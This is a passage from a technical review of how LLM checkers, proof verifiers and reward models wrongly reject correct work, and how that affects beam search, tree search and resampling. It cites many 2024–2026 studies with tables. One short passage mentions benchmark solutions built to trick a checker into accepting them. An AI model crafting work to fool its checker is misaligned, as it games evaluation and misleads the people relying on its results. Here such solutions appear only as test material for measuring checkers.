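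The overall false rejection rate of 37% (587 of 1,566 valid solutions) can mislead, because most of those rejections came from programs that rejected every solution. The other 147 programs rejected only 36 of 1,015 valid solutions, or 3.5%. On a third of its tasks, an agent would therefore have a checker that rejects everything, and on most of the rest the checker would make few or no mistakes.

As with the 16 walks in Flow-of-Options, an agent can often get past scattered errors by trying again. If the checker rejected each valid solution independently with a probability of 37%, it would reject three different valid solutions in a row only about 5% of the time. Because the errors in this set are concentrated, the agent would fail on at least 34% of tasks, however many valid solutions it submitted.

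Some false rejections fall between the two patterns. The model Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a program to check calls to a DNA-analysis tool that has an optional setting. Under the tool's rules, omitting the setting is the same as choosing "insertion", but the program treated an omitted setting as blank. It rejected the four valid solutions that omitted the setting and accepted the five that included it. Resubmitting one of the four unchanged would not have helped, but a slightly different version that included the setting would have passed.

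The benchmark also includes solutions designed to trick a checker into accepting them. On software tasks, the programs of 17 of the 19 models accepted 0.0% of these after rounding. Some of the 17 were still very poor checkers. For example, GPT-5.1's programs rejected 94% of the invalid software changes but accepted none of the valid ones.

One known valid solution is enough to expose a checking program that rejects everything, but an agent working on a new task usually doesn't have such a solution. It sees only that every attempt has failed, which is also what it would see if the task were too hard for it.

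## How checkers reject correct reasoning steps and proofs

A plan validator can simulate a plan to see whether it reaches the goal, but a checker can't simulate a reasoning step written in ordinary language. It has to judge whether the conclusion follows from what came before, even though writers leave gaps. They skip routine inferences, write "similarly" instead of repeating a calculation, and rely on conventions that specialists share. A false rejection occurs when the checker objects to a gap that a competent reader could fill. If the checker instead fills a gap with something the argument doesn't supply, the result is a false acceptance.

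### Several inferences in one step

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a valid step that a language model rejected, apparently because the step combined several inferences. The paper's benchmark has 900 logic problems, each with 2 to 19 valid proofs, and the tested models must find as many proofs as they can.

The step used three premises, which the paper prints in abbreviated form:

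- At least one of two conditions holds, labelled "research team" and "medicinal plant".
- If the research-team condition holds, there is no infection.
- If the medicinal-plant condition holds, there is no infection.

Both possibilities lead to the same result, so there is no infection. This conclusion requires three small inferences, one for each possibility and one to combine them, and the step made all three at once.

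The model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged the step invalid. The same model also translated the step into formal logic for Prover9, an automated theorem prover, which confirmed that the step was valid. The model was able to translate the premises, so its error probably arose in judging whether the conclusion followed from them.

An invalid step elsewhere in the paper shows why a judge might reject conclusions drawn from either-or statements. The premises are that a research team does its fieldwork in spring or summer, and that it completes its study if it works in summer. The solution concludes that the team completes its study, without citing anything about what happens if it works in spring. A judge that rejected every conclusion of this kind would catch the mistake, but it would also reject the valid step.

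The paper also gives an example of the opposite error, in which a solution derived a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. Prover9 rejected the step, while the language-model judges accepted it. The uncited rule was among the problem's premises, so the conclusion did follow from them. Wu and colleagues consider this kind of leniency the more severe failure, which makes sense for grading proofs. But for an agent that only needs to know whether it can build on the conclusion, rejecting the step would do more harm than accepting it.

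When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged steps directly, it agreed with human annotators on 77% of them, even with a reference proof to compare against. Translation combined with Prover9 agreed with the annotators on 98.8% without a reference proof. Both figures count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected steps together, so they don't give a false rejection rate.

### Gaps that only specialists can fill

Proofs in research mathematics leave larger gaps. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested several ways of checking 21 AI-written proofs from FirstProof, a public set of research problems. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

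Two of the methods gave a model the whole proof with an ordinary prompt, and a third had it judge one sentence at a time. Sun's own method makes the model write out each deduction in more detail and record whether each fact it uses comes from the proof, outside literature or routine background. The model must support each outside theorem with a proof or a precise source. It can call a step flawed only if it identifies a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it then re-examines that objection before rejecting the proof.

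The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Invalid proofs missed (of 10) | Discrimination J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 0.52 |
| Whole proof, Codex 5.4 with a strict prompt | 3.67 | 2 | 0.47 |
| One sentence at a time, Codex 5.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Sun's strict step-by-step method | 3 | 0 | 0.73 |

Sun counted an invalid proof as caught only if the checker rejected it and located a real error, so the checker may have rejected some of the proofs counted as missed, but for the wrong reason.

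The strict method eliminated false acceptances but still rejected 3 of the 11 valid proofs, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with an ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompts repeatedly produced objections to standard notation or to gaps that didn't exist, and the proofs they rejected included 7B, 8B and 9A. The strict method accepted 8B and 9A but rejected 7B and both valid proofs of problem 10, so writing out the details removed some unfounded objections and created new ones.

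The proofs of problem 10 invert the diagonal entries of a matrix, which is impossible if any of them is zero. The problem statement specifies only that the matrix is positive semi-definite, which allows zeros on the diagonal. Specialists assume the entries are strictly positive in this setting. The checker's objection was fair to the text as written, and the rejection counts as false only under the specialists' convention. Sun calls such objections "pedantic hyper-rigor" and argues that they reveal ambiguities in the benchmark.

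The checker rejected Proof 7B for a similar reason. The proof concerns a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group. Researchers in the field assume such subgroups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, but the general definition doesn't guarantee this, so the checker rejected the assumption. When Sun supplied a reference solution and the original problem conditions, the method accepted the proof.

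The stopping rules can also cause false rejections. The method accepts a proof only after verifying every step, and rejects it after five consecutive rounds without progress. A model that can't find the source for a well-known theorem may therefore reject a proof even though it has found no error.

There were only 11 valid proofs, so one verdict changes the false rejection rate by nine percentage points. Sun found that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps", but suspects that Gemini's training included discussions of FirstProof. If it did not, a simple prompt with a suitable model can avoid all of these false rejections.

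### Competition proofs: more leniency than strictness

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) found more leniency than strictness in competition mathematics, where the conventions are more familiar. They used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to filter out bad solutions. The model first compared the final answer with the known one, then checked whether each step was justified.

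To test the filter, the researchers compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with GPT-5.4's and inspected the 17 disagreements. The filter was wrong in 13 of them, accepting 10 solutions that left out an important step and rejecting 3 correct ones.

In two of the three false rejections, the solution proved one case and applied the same argument to the others, and the filter rejected it for not spelling out the analogy. In the third, a reworded geometry problem described one point incorrectly. The solution identified the mistake and made an assumption to recover the intended problem, and the filter rejected it for that assumption.

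Three is a minimum because the inspection couldn't reveal errors that both models made. The study doesn't report how many of the 200 solutions were correct, so it gives no false rejection rate.

In a separate test, the two models judged whether 100 correct solutions used a requested technique. They disagreed on 14. In 5 of those, GPT-5.4, the stronger model, was too strict, either because the solution didn't name the technique or because the description of the technique was vague.

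### How often checkers err in each direction

In larger measurements, some checkers err more by rejecting correct answers and others by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite results for three checkers of mathematical answers. The first two come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Cai and colleagues, which used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The third comes from *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, by El Mansouri and colleagues. The last column shows the result of the formula for mistaken rejections when the generator is right 80% of the time.

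| Checker | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | J | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 49% |
| Rule-based program, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | 29% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 62% |

The language model accepts wrong answers twice as often as it rejects correct ones, but about half of its rejections would still be mistakes. Even a lenient checker can therefore be unreliable for deciding which answers an agent should discard.

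The reward model's 2.0% may be too favourable, because El Mansouri and colleagues artificially corrupted responses to create the wrong ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than natural errors. A reward model produces a score, so its error rates depend on the cut-off for acceptance. A lower cut-off would reduce false rejections but accept more wrong answers.

Self-checks of answers about medical images favor acceptance much more strongly. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions from five medical-image datasets and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. False acceptances were more common than false rejections in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

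This is good evidence that false acceptance can be the bigger problem, but false rejections weren't rare. The published averages imply that the models rejected about 16% of their correct answers, almost the same rate as the language model in the table. Their J was only 0.11, so both acceptances and rejections carried little information.

Making a lenient checker stricter can increase false rejections, as the researchers' remedy shows. For each answer it has accepted, the model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. It then identifies a visual feature that would distinguish the two answers and checks the image for that feature with both answers hidden. It keeps the first answer only if this observation supports it. This procedure cut the false acceptance rate to 40% and doubled J to 0.22, but it raised the false rejection rate from about 16% to 38%. On the hardest of the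 five datasets for this method, it rejected 54% of correct answers and performed barely better than chance. The procedure never reconsiders an initial rejection, so it can add false rejections but can't remove any.

By contrast, models that check scientific claims tend to reject true claims more often than they accept ordinary false ones. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave eight proprietary models claims about clinical trials, tables and charts, together with the evidence, and found this pattern in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. On charts, GPT-5.4 rejected 44% of the true claims and accepted 7.5% of the false ones.

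The balance between false acceptances and false rejections changed when the researchers put the error in a less obvious part of the claim, such as a relationship between two trends, and left the most prominent part true. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash's false acceptance rate rose from 13% to 39%, while it rejected 24% of the true claims, so whether it is strict or lenient depends on the errors it has to catch.

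### What makes a checker strict or lenient

Changing the prompt can make a checker stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling correct work from wrong. Liu and colleagues tried five prompts on Gemini 3.0 Flash. The most permissive told it to accept a claim unless the evidence contradicted it, and the strictest told it to list every part of the claim and require support for each. Stricter prompts caught more false claims with hidden faults, but they also rejected more true ones. The results fell on a single trade-off curve, as did those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is stricter by default. Sun found that checking one sentence at a time reduced both kinds of error compared with the ordinary prompts, so changing the method can do more than adjust strictness.

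False rejections are also concentrated on difficult problems. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification*, by Zhou and colleagues, in which a checker without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A checker that can't solve a problem presumably has less basis for recognizing a correct solution. An average over all problems hides this difference, and an agent is most likely to need several attempts on the problems where its checker is least reliable.

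Checkers can reject correct answers written in an unfamiliar form, even when the content is simple. Rule-based programs may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. On general-science questions, where answers vary more in wording, rule-based checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. Language models tolerate such differences better, but changing the words can mislead them too, as when GPT-4 rejected nearly all valid Mystery Blocksworld plans.

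When evidence is missing or hard to read, whether a checker accepts or rejects an answer depends on what it does by default. In the claims study, the models were supposed to accept a claim only if the evidence supported all of it. GPT-5.4 rejected 20% of true claims about clinical-trial text, 25% about tables and 44% about charts, where it had to read the evidence from an image. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models reject a claim when they are unsure. The medical models also had to extract evidence from images, but they usually accepted a plausible answer that they couldn't properly test. When they answered a question again without seeing their first, wrong answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time, so the second attempt gave them little reason to reject the first.

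A checker's verdict can also depend on which model wrote the answer. Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when a model judged its own error, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

That comparison included only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether models are equally lenient toward their own correct work. GPT-4's lower false rejection rate on its own Blocksworld plans may be evidence that they are. If the pattern is general, a checker independent of the generator would catch more errors but also reject more correct work, and self-checks would have a low false rejection rate partly because they accept nearly everything.

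### Wrong solutions rejected for bad reasons

Some published counts of "false positives" greatly overstate false rejections. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve problems from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition), then check its own solutions. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each solution was correct and whether the reason for each rejection identified the actual error.

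The study counts a false positive when the checker rejects a correct solution, and also when it rejects a wrong solution but gives a bad reason. Only the first is a false rejection. The second does no harm to a search that discards the solution, but it can mislead an agent that uses the criticism to write a better solution.

The study also reports what share of the rejections of wrong solutions had a valid reason, so these can be separated from rejections without one. The strict prompt in the table instructs the model to accept a solution only if every part is supported.

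| Problems and prompt | Reported false positives | Wrong solutions rejected for a bad reason | Correct solutions rejected | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, ordinary | 82 | 56 | 26 of 69 | 38% |
| GPQA Diamond, strict | 94 | 64 | 30 of 69 | 43% |
| AIME, ordinary | 93 | 87 | 6 of 27 | 22% |
| AIME, strict | 101 | 93 | 8 of 27 | 30% |

The model's false rejection rate on AIME was 22%. Not all of its 93 false positives were correct solutions that it rejected, and counting them all that way, against the 21 correct solutions it accepted, would give a rate of 82%.

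The mixed count also distorts the effect of the strict prompt. That prompt added 12 false positives on GPQA Diamond and 8 on AIME, but only 4 of the 12 and 2 of the 8 were correct solutions. Across both sets, the model rejected 6 more correct solutions and accepted 27 fewer wrong ones (83 instead of 110). Liu and colleagues nevertheless take the high number of false positives under this prompt as a sign that it makes the model reject too many correct solutions.

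## What false rejections do to a search over several paths

A tree search, such as the Tree of Thoughts method described earlier, explores several partial solutions at once. When the checker wrongly rejects a step, the search loses that step and every solution that could have been reached from it.

### Keeping the best few paths

The simplest common way to search over several paths is step-level beam search. The model writes K possible first steps, the checker scores them, and the program keeps the best b and deletes the rest. The model then writes K/b continuations of each remaining path, which brings the total back to K, and the cycle repeats until the b remaining solutions are complete. With K = 64 and b = 8, the program deletes 56 of 64 paths at every step.

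Beam search deletes a path whenever b others score higher, even if the path's own score is good. Most deletions of viable paths do no harm, because the search needs only one of them to reach a correct answer. The serious mistake is deleting the last viable path, because every later step then extends a path that can't lead to a correct answer.

### How false rejections add up with depth

Suppose that a checker accepts or rejects each step separately, and wrongly rejects a correct step with probability r. A viable path of d steps survives only if the checker accepts all of them. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is

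(1 − r)ᵈ

With r = 10% and d = 10, a viable path survives only 35% of the time.

| False rejection rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

To give a viable path a 90% chance of surviving 50 steps, the checker would need a false rejection rate of about 0.2% per step. Phua and colleagues prove that the tolerable rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of checks. They also show that, if the rate varies from step to step, putting the average into the formula gives an upper bound on the path's chance of surviving. For example, a checker that always rejects one particular step out of ten and never rejects the other nine has an average rate of 10%, but it rejects every viable path.

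Having several viable paths helps a great deal if the checker's errors are independent. With five separate paths of ten steps and r = 10%, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ ≈ 88%

If the false rejections have one shared cause, such as a technique that all five use, the checker accepts or rejects all five together and the chance stays at 35%. The chance in a real search probably falls between these two figures, because paths in a tree share their early steps.

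Some methods deliberately apply one rejection to many paths. *CORE* (2026) describes a search that explains a failure by identifying the combination of decisions at fault, then rules out that combination everywhere. This saves a lot of checking when the explanation is right, but the method's guarantees depend on a sound verifier. A mistaken explanation could delete every path containing that combination.

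Phua and colleagues also measured how much the artificial errors in their exact checker damaged the search. The solver had to set each of 50 variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. In one set of runs, the checker wrongly rejected viable states, and in another it wrongly accepted dead ends.

| Error rate added | Puzzles solved with false rejections | Puzzles solved with false acceptances |
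|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 30% | 17% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

False acceptances only delayed the solver, because it still turned back when it reached a contradiction. It solved 51% of the puzzles without a look-ahead checker, so a checker with a 20% false rejection rate was hardly better than none, and one with a 30% rate was much worse.

At a 10% error rate, the solver found a solution to 89% of the puzzles. The formula for a single path gives only 12%, because a route to a solution involved about 20 checks. The solver evidently did better because most puzzles had several routes to a solution. The test used a puzzle solver and artificial errors, so its exact thresholds may not apply to language-model agents.

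### When guided search loses to repeated sampling

The simple alternative to tree search is repeated sampling, in which the model writes several complete solutions without checks along the way. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared the two using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, both with about 7 billion parameters. The test problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

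The beam search was guided by either a value model, which predicted eventual success, or a process reward model, which judged the steps. Both checkers were trained from the same models that wrote the solutions.

The comparison measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, but beam search had the advantage of more computation because it generated eight candidates per step for every path it kept.

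With one finished solution, search guided by the process reward model beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The next table gives the difference in coverage between guided search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. A positive number means guided search did better. The "unfamiliar" problems come from a difficulty level that the researchers left out of the training data.

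| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
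| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The loss at 32 solutions was generally larger on hard and unfamiliar problems, where an agent most needs a search. The pattern was clearest for the value model. With the process reward model, the loss was slightly smaller at Level 5 than at Level 4, and unfamiliarity made little difference at Level 5.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues had to determine which partial solutions were viable. They had the model finish each one 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and counted it as viable if any attempt reached the right answer. This method can miss viable partial solutions that are hard to finish. If only 5% of attempts from a partial solution reach the right answer, all 16 will fail 44% of the time. The method can also count a partial solution as viable when faulty reasoning happens to produce the right answer.

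By this measure, the value model had pruned every viable path in 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and problem set. In the others, the generator had failed to write a viable path at some step. This breakdown covers only the value model, with K = 64 and b = 8. The value model most often pruned every viable path when few candidates were viable.

High coverage is most useful if the agent can recognise a correct solution, for example by running a proof checker. Otherwise it has to choose among 32 answers, and repeated sampling may lose some of its advantage. The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024 and didn't test whether larger checkers or more training data would help. The researchers suspect that noisy training data contributed to the process reward model's weaker results.

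### Why more candidates can make pruning worse

Writing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also gives more wrong paths a chance to score too high. Yu and colleagues saw this effect when they increased the number of candidate first steps to as many as 256. More problems then had a viable candidate, but the checkers became only slightly better at keeping one, and sometimes worse.

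Suppose that only one candidate path is viable and that each wrong one independently has a 5% chance of outscoring it. If the program keeps only the top path, it keeps the viable one 70% of the time with 8 candidates but only 4% of the time with 64. If it keeps the top eight of 64, it keeps the viable path 99% of the time, because at least eight wrong paths would have to outscore the viable one to push it out.

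Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. A wider beam reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and the risks at successive steps compound as in the depth formula. A weak generator increases the risk because it writes fewer viable paths and more wrong ones that compete with them.

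Their proof assumes that the checker's errors don't grow as a solution gets longer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) instead found that step scores became less reliable with depth. If that is generally true, long solutions are at even greater risk than the proof suggests.

The scores don't have to be far off for a beam search to delete the right path. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, give an example about a triathlon. Jon finishes in 170 minutes and beats James by 10 minutes, so James must have taken 180. A process reward model scored four possible steps as follows:

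| Step | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| James took 170 − 10 = 160 minutes | No | 0.710 |
| Total time is 170 − 10 = 160 minutes | No | 0.661 |
| Total time is 10 minutes longer | Yes | 0.657 |
| Total time is 10 minutes longer (another candidate) | Yes | 0.648 |

A program that kept only the top two steps would delete both correct steps, one of them by a margin of 0.004. If it kept three, it would retain a correct step and the search could still succeed.

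Lee and colleagues trace such scores to how developers train these checkers. If a step goes wrong only in its last few words, the whole step counts as wrong in the training data, so the checker learns to give low scores to promising beginnings too. Their alternative, a token-supervised value model, learns a value for each token (a word or part of a word). They sample many solutions to a training problem. For each token, they take the solutions that are identical up to that point and use the share that reach the right answer as the token's label. If three solutions share an opening and one reaches the right answer, each token in the opening gets a value of 0.33.

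On GSM8K, this reduced the false rejection rate by 8 to 14 points compared with the process reward model, while the other kind of error changed by no more than one point. The results on MATH suggest that the reduction mattered especially for pruning. With Llama 3 8B MetaMath as the generator, the new model was slightly worse at choosing among 256 finished solutions (43.4% correct, compared with 44.4%), but it raised beam search accuracy from 42.2% to 45.0%. The test had only 500 problems, so these differences amount to five and 14 problems.

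### Relying less on the scores

If a checker deletes too many viable paths, one remedy is to follow its scores less closely. Yu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the first, the program draws paths at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance. A setting called the temperature controls how much the scores matter. They matter a great deal at a temperature of 0.1 but hardly at all at 10. If the scores range from 0 to 1, the top path at a temperature of 10 is at most about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the bottom one.

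The other method completes each partial solution once and has the same checker score the result. If v is the score of the partial solution and R is the score of the completed one, the program ranks the path by

λR + (1 − λ)v

With λ = 1, only the completed solution counts. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each method led the program to keep at least one viable path at selection steps where one was available.

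| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Trial completion, λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Trial completion, λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

Selecting paths almost at random, with little regard for the value model's scores, kept a viable path more often than following the scores. One possible reason is that the eight best-scored paths often resemble each other, so a single misjudgment can affect all of them, while eight random paths are more varied. But the researchers measured only the selection steps and didn't report how many more problems the changed search would solve. A nearly random search also uses much of its computation on bad paths.

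Joo and Klabjan seek variety without giving up the scores. Their program chooses a set of paths that maximises

total score − B√S

where S is the sum of the similarities between all pairs of paths in the set, including each path with itself, and B sets the strength of the penalty. For eight identical paths √S is 8, and for eight completely different ones it is only about 2.8. A group of near-copies therefore needs much higher scores to fill the beam.

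On MATH-500, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 4.4 points over plain beam search, depending on the generator and the budget. The paper's reported average improvement of 17–35% looks larger partly because it is relative and includes AIME, where the models solved so few problems that a small gain is a large percentage increase.

The same experiments partly reproduce the 2025 result under a stricter test, in which the checker also has to choose the final answer. Plain beam search did not consistently beat best-of-N, which writes N complete solutions and picks the one with the highest score. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a budget of 16, beam search solved 72.4% of MATH-500, against 75.2% for best-of-N. With Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 64, beam search was slightly ahead, with 66.4% against 65.8%.

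The rule for dividing search effort also affects accuracy. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found that a tree search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero got worse with a large budget. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.7% to 53.6%, because the search concentrated on a few steps and explored possibly better ones too little.

Their replacement, sequential halving, tries every candidate step before dropping any. With eight possible steps and 24 trials, it gives each step one trial and drops the weaker half. It then gives the remaining four steps two trials each and the last two steps four each. With the same value model and a large budget, accuracy rose to 58.4%, so the value model's errors did not make the earlier decline unavoidable.

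These 2026 studies replicate the result of Yu and colleagues and narrow its scope, but they also used small models. Ugadiarov and colleagues used Llama2-7B, a 2023 model. The studies do not show how much guided search loses with current reasoning models and stronger checkers.

### How accurate the checker has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes a few complete programs and a checker picks one. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for two sets of questions, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K. The researchers simulated checkers of different accuracy by taking the correct score and inverting it at a chosen rate.

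When the checker was at most 80% accurate, tree search did worse than re-ranking on all three sets. At 90% accuracy, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform re-ranking. Since the simulation inverted scores for correct and wrong programs equally often, 90% accuracy corresponds roughly to a false rejection rate of 10%, a false acceptance rate of 10% and a J of 0.8. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as re-ranking.

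A checker can reach 90% on a test and still not be good enough for a search. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was given the results of running the queries, it ranked the correct query above the wrong one in 90.0% of test pairs from Spider. Tree search with this checker answered 66.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking. A fixed set of pairs may be an easier test than a search, because a search keeps producing new programs and favours any that the checker mistakenly scores too high.

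This tree search kept low-scored partial programs in a queue and could return to them, but Chen and colleagues found that it often committed to a high-scoring wrong partial program and hardly explored the others. They examined 28 Spider questions that re-ranking answered correctly and tree search didn't. In 17, the checker had scored a wrong program higher than a correct one. In the other 11, the search ended before it found a correct program. A low rank can therefore have the same effect as deletion if the search stops too soon.

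The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still lists 90% accuracy as a requirement for tree search. The depth formula suggests that no single figure can apply to every task. A 10% false rejection rate may be tolerable for a database query with three or four parts, but it would remove nearly every viable 50-step path.

### Losing the best answer but still finding one

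Coverage counts all correct solutions equally, which makes sense for a mathematics problem with one answer, where extra viable paths only protect against losing the others. In an open-ended task such as designing a machine-learning program, several paths may work but differ in quality, so a search can return a working answer and still miss a better one.

The earlier example with five viable paths shows the difference. Suppose that each leads to a working program, that one is the best, and that the agent picks the best program it has left. With a 35% survival rate for each path, the results are as follows:

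| Checker's errors | Agent finds a working program | Agent finds the best program |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each path | 88% | 35% |
| Shared by all five paths | 35% | 35% |

If errors are independent, the agent returns a working but inferior program 53% of the time. Having other viable paths makes complete failure less likely, but it doesn't make the best path less likely to be rejected.

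The gap widens if the best path is also unusual and the checker wrongly rejects unusual work more often, as GPT-4 did with valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the steps in four familiar paths and 20% of the steps in the best one. After ten steps, the agent has a working program 98% of the time, but it has the best one only 11% of the time.

A success rate of 98% would give little reason to suspect the checker, and the same kind of loss could have gone unnoticed in the successful runs in *Flow-of-Options*. To measure it, researchers would have to compare both the number of successful runs and the quality of the best solutions with and without the checker.

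## Resampling and repair after a false rejection

After a rejection, an agent can resample by drawing a new candidate, or repair the rejected one by rewriting it. The *Flow-of-Options* agent resamples. If the rejection was false, resampling discards a correct candidate but doesn't affect the next draw. Repair can turn the correct candidate into a wrong one, which the checker may then accept. GPT-4 lost most of its correct graph colourings by repairing them after false rejections.

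### Drawing again until the checker accepts

Suppose that a share p of candidates is correct, and that the checker has a false rejection rate r and a false acceptance rate a. If all draws and verdicts are independent, the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt is

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The agent then needs 1/s attempts on average, and the share of accepted answers that are correct is

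p(1 − r)/s

Suppose an agent generates a new answer independently after each rejection, and 60% of its answers are correct. If its checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, it accepts 52% of all answers. The agent then needs 1.9 attempts on average to get an answer accepted, and 92% of accepted answers are correct. With no false rejections, it would need 1.6 attempts on average, and 94% of accepted answers would be correct.

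| False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Average attempts | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.6 | 94% |
| 20% | 10% | 1.9 | 92% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.9 | 88% |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 60% |
| 0% | 30% | 1.4 | 83% |

When the agent resamples after each rejection, false rejections mainly increase the number of attempts. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/a, where p is the chance that an attempt is correct, r is the false rejection rate and a is the false acceptance rate. Raising r from 0% to 20% cuts these odds by a fifth, while raising a from 10% to 30% cuts them by two thirds. With r = 90% and a = 10%, the checker accepts correct and wrong answers equally often (J = 0), so the agent makes an average of ten attempts to get the same accuracy as it would without a checker.

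A high false rejection rate can be worth accepting. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses checkers that give a score, so the developer can choose the cut-off. If a stricter cut-off raises the false rejection rate r from 20% to 80% but lowers the false acceptance rate a from 10% to 1%, the agent needs an average of 8.1 attempts instead of 1.9, and its accuracy rises from 92% to 97%. In a tree search, however, an 80% false rejection rate at each step would delete almost every viable path.

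Dorner and colleagues compare resampling with best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N candidates. They prove that resampling is at least as accurate for the same average number of candidates, provided that answers with higher scores are always more likely to be correct. As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit, which depends on how well the checker separates correct from wrong answers at the very top of its scale.

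A checker's accuracy at a lenient cut-off is a poor predictor of its accuracy at a strict one. When Qwen3-1.7B answered GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good checkers as long as the agent drew few candidates, but their performance differed when it drew more. A trial with one or two attempts per problem could have missed the difference.

### Problems whose correct answers never pass

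The formulas describe a single problem, and averaging r over many problems can hide a serious failure. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued that false rejections are less of a problem than false acceptances because the agent can keep drawing new solutions. They noted an exception for checkers that reject every correct solution, but said it was unclear whether this happens in practice. The all-reject programs that Yin and colleagues found show that such checkers do occur.

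Suppose the checker's 20% false rejection rate comes from rejecting every correct answer to a fifth of the problems and none to the others. On the affected problems, only wrong answers can pass, so the agent accepts a wrong answer after 25 attempts on average. Overall accuracy falls to 75%, compared with 92% when the false rejections are spread evenly across problems, and the average number of attempts rises from 1.9 to 6.3.

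A limit on attempts helps in this case. If the agent gives up after ten rejections, it accepts a wrong answer on only about a third of the affected problems. It would almost never see ten rejections in a row on unaffected problems.

### Limits on the number of attempts

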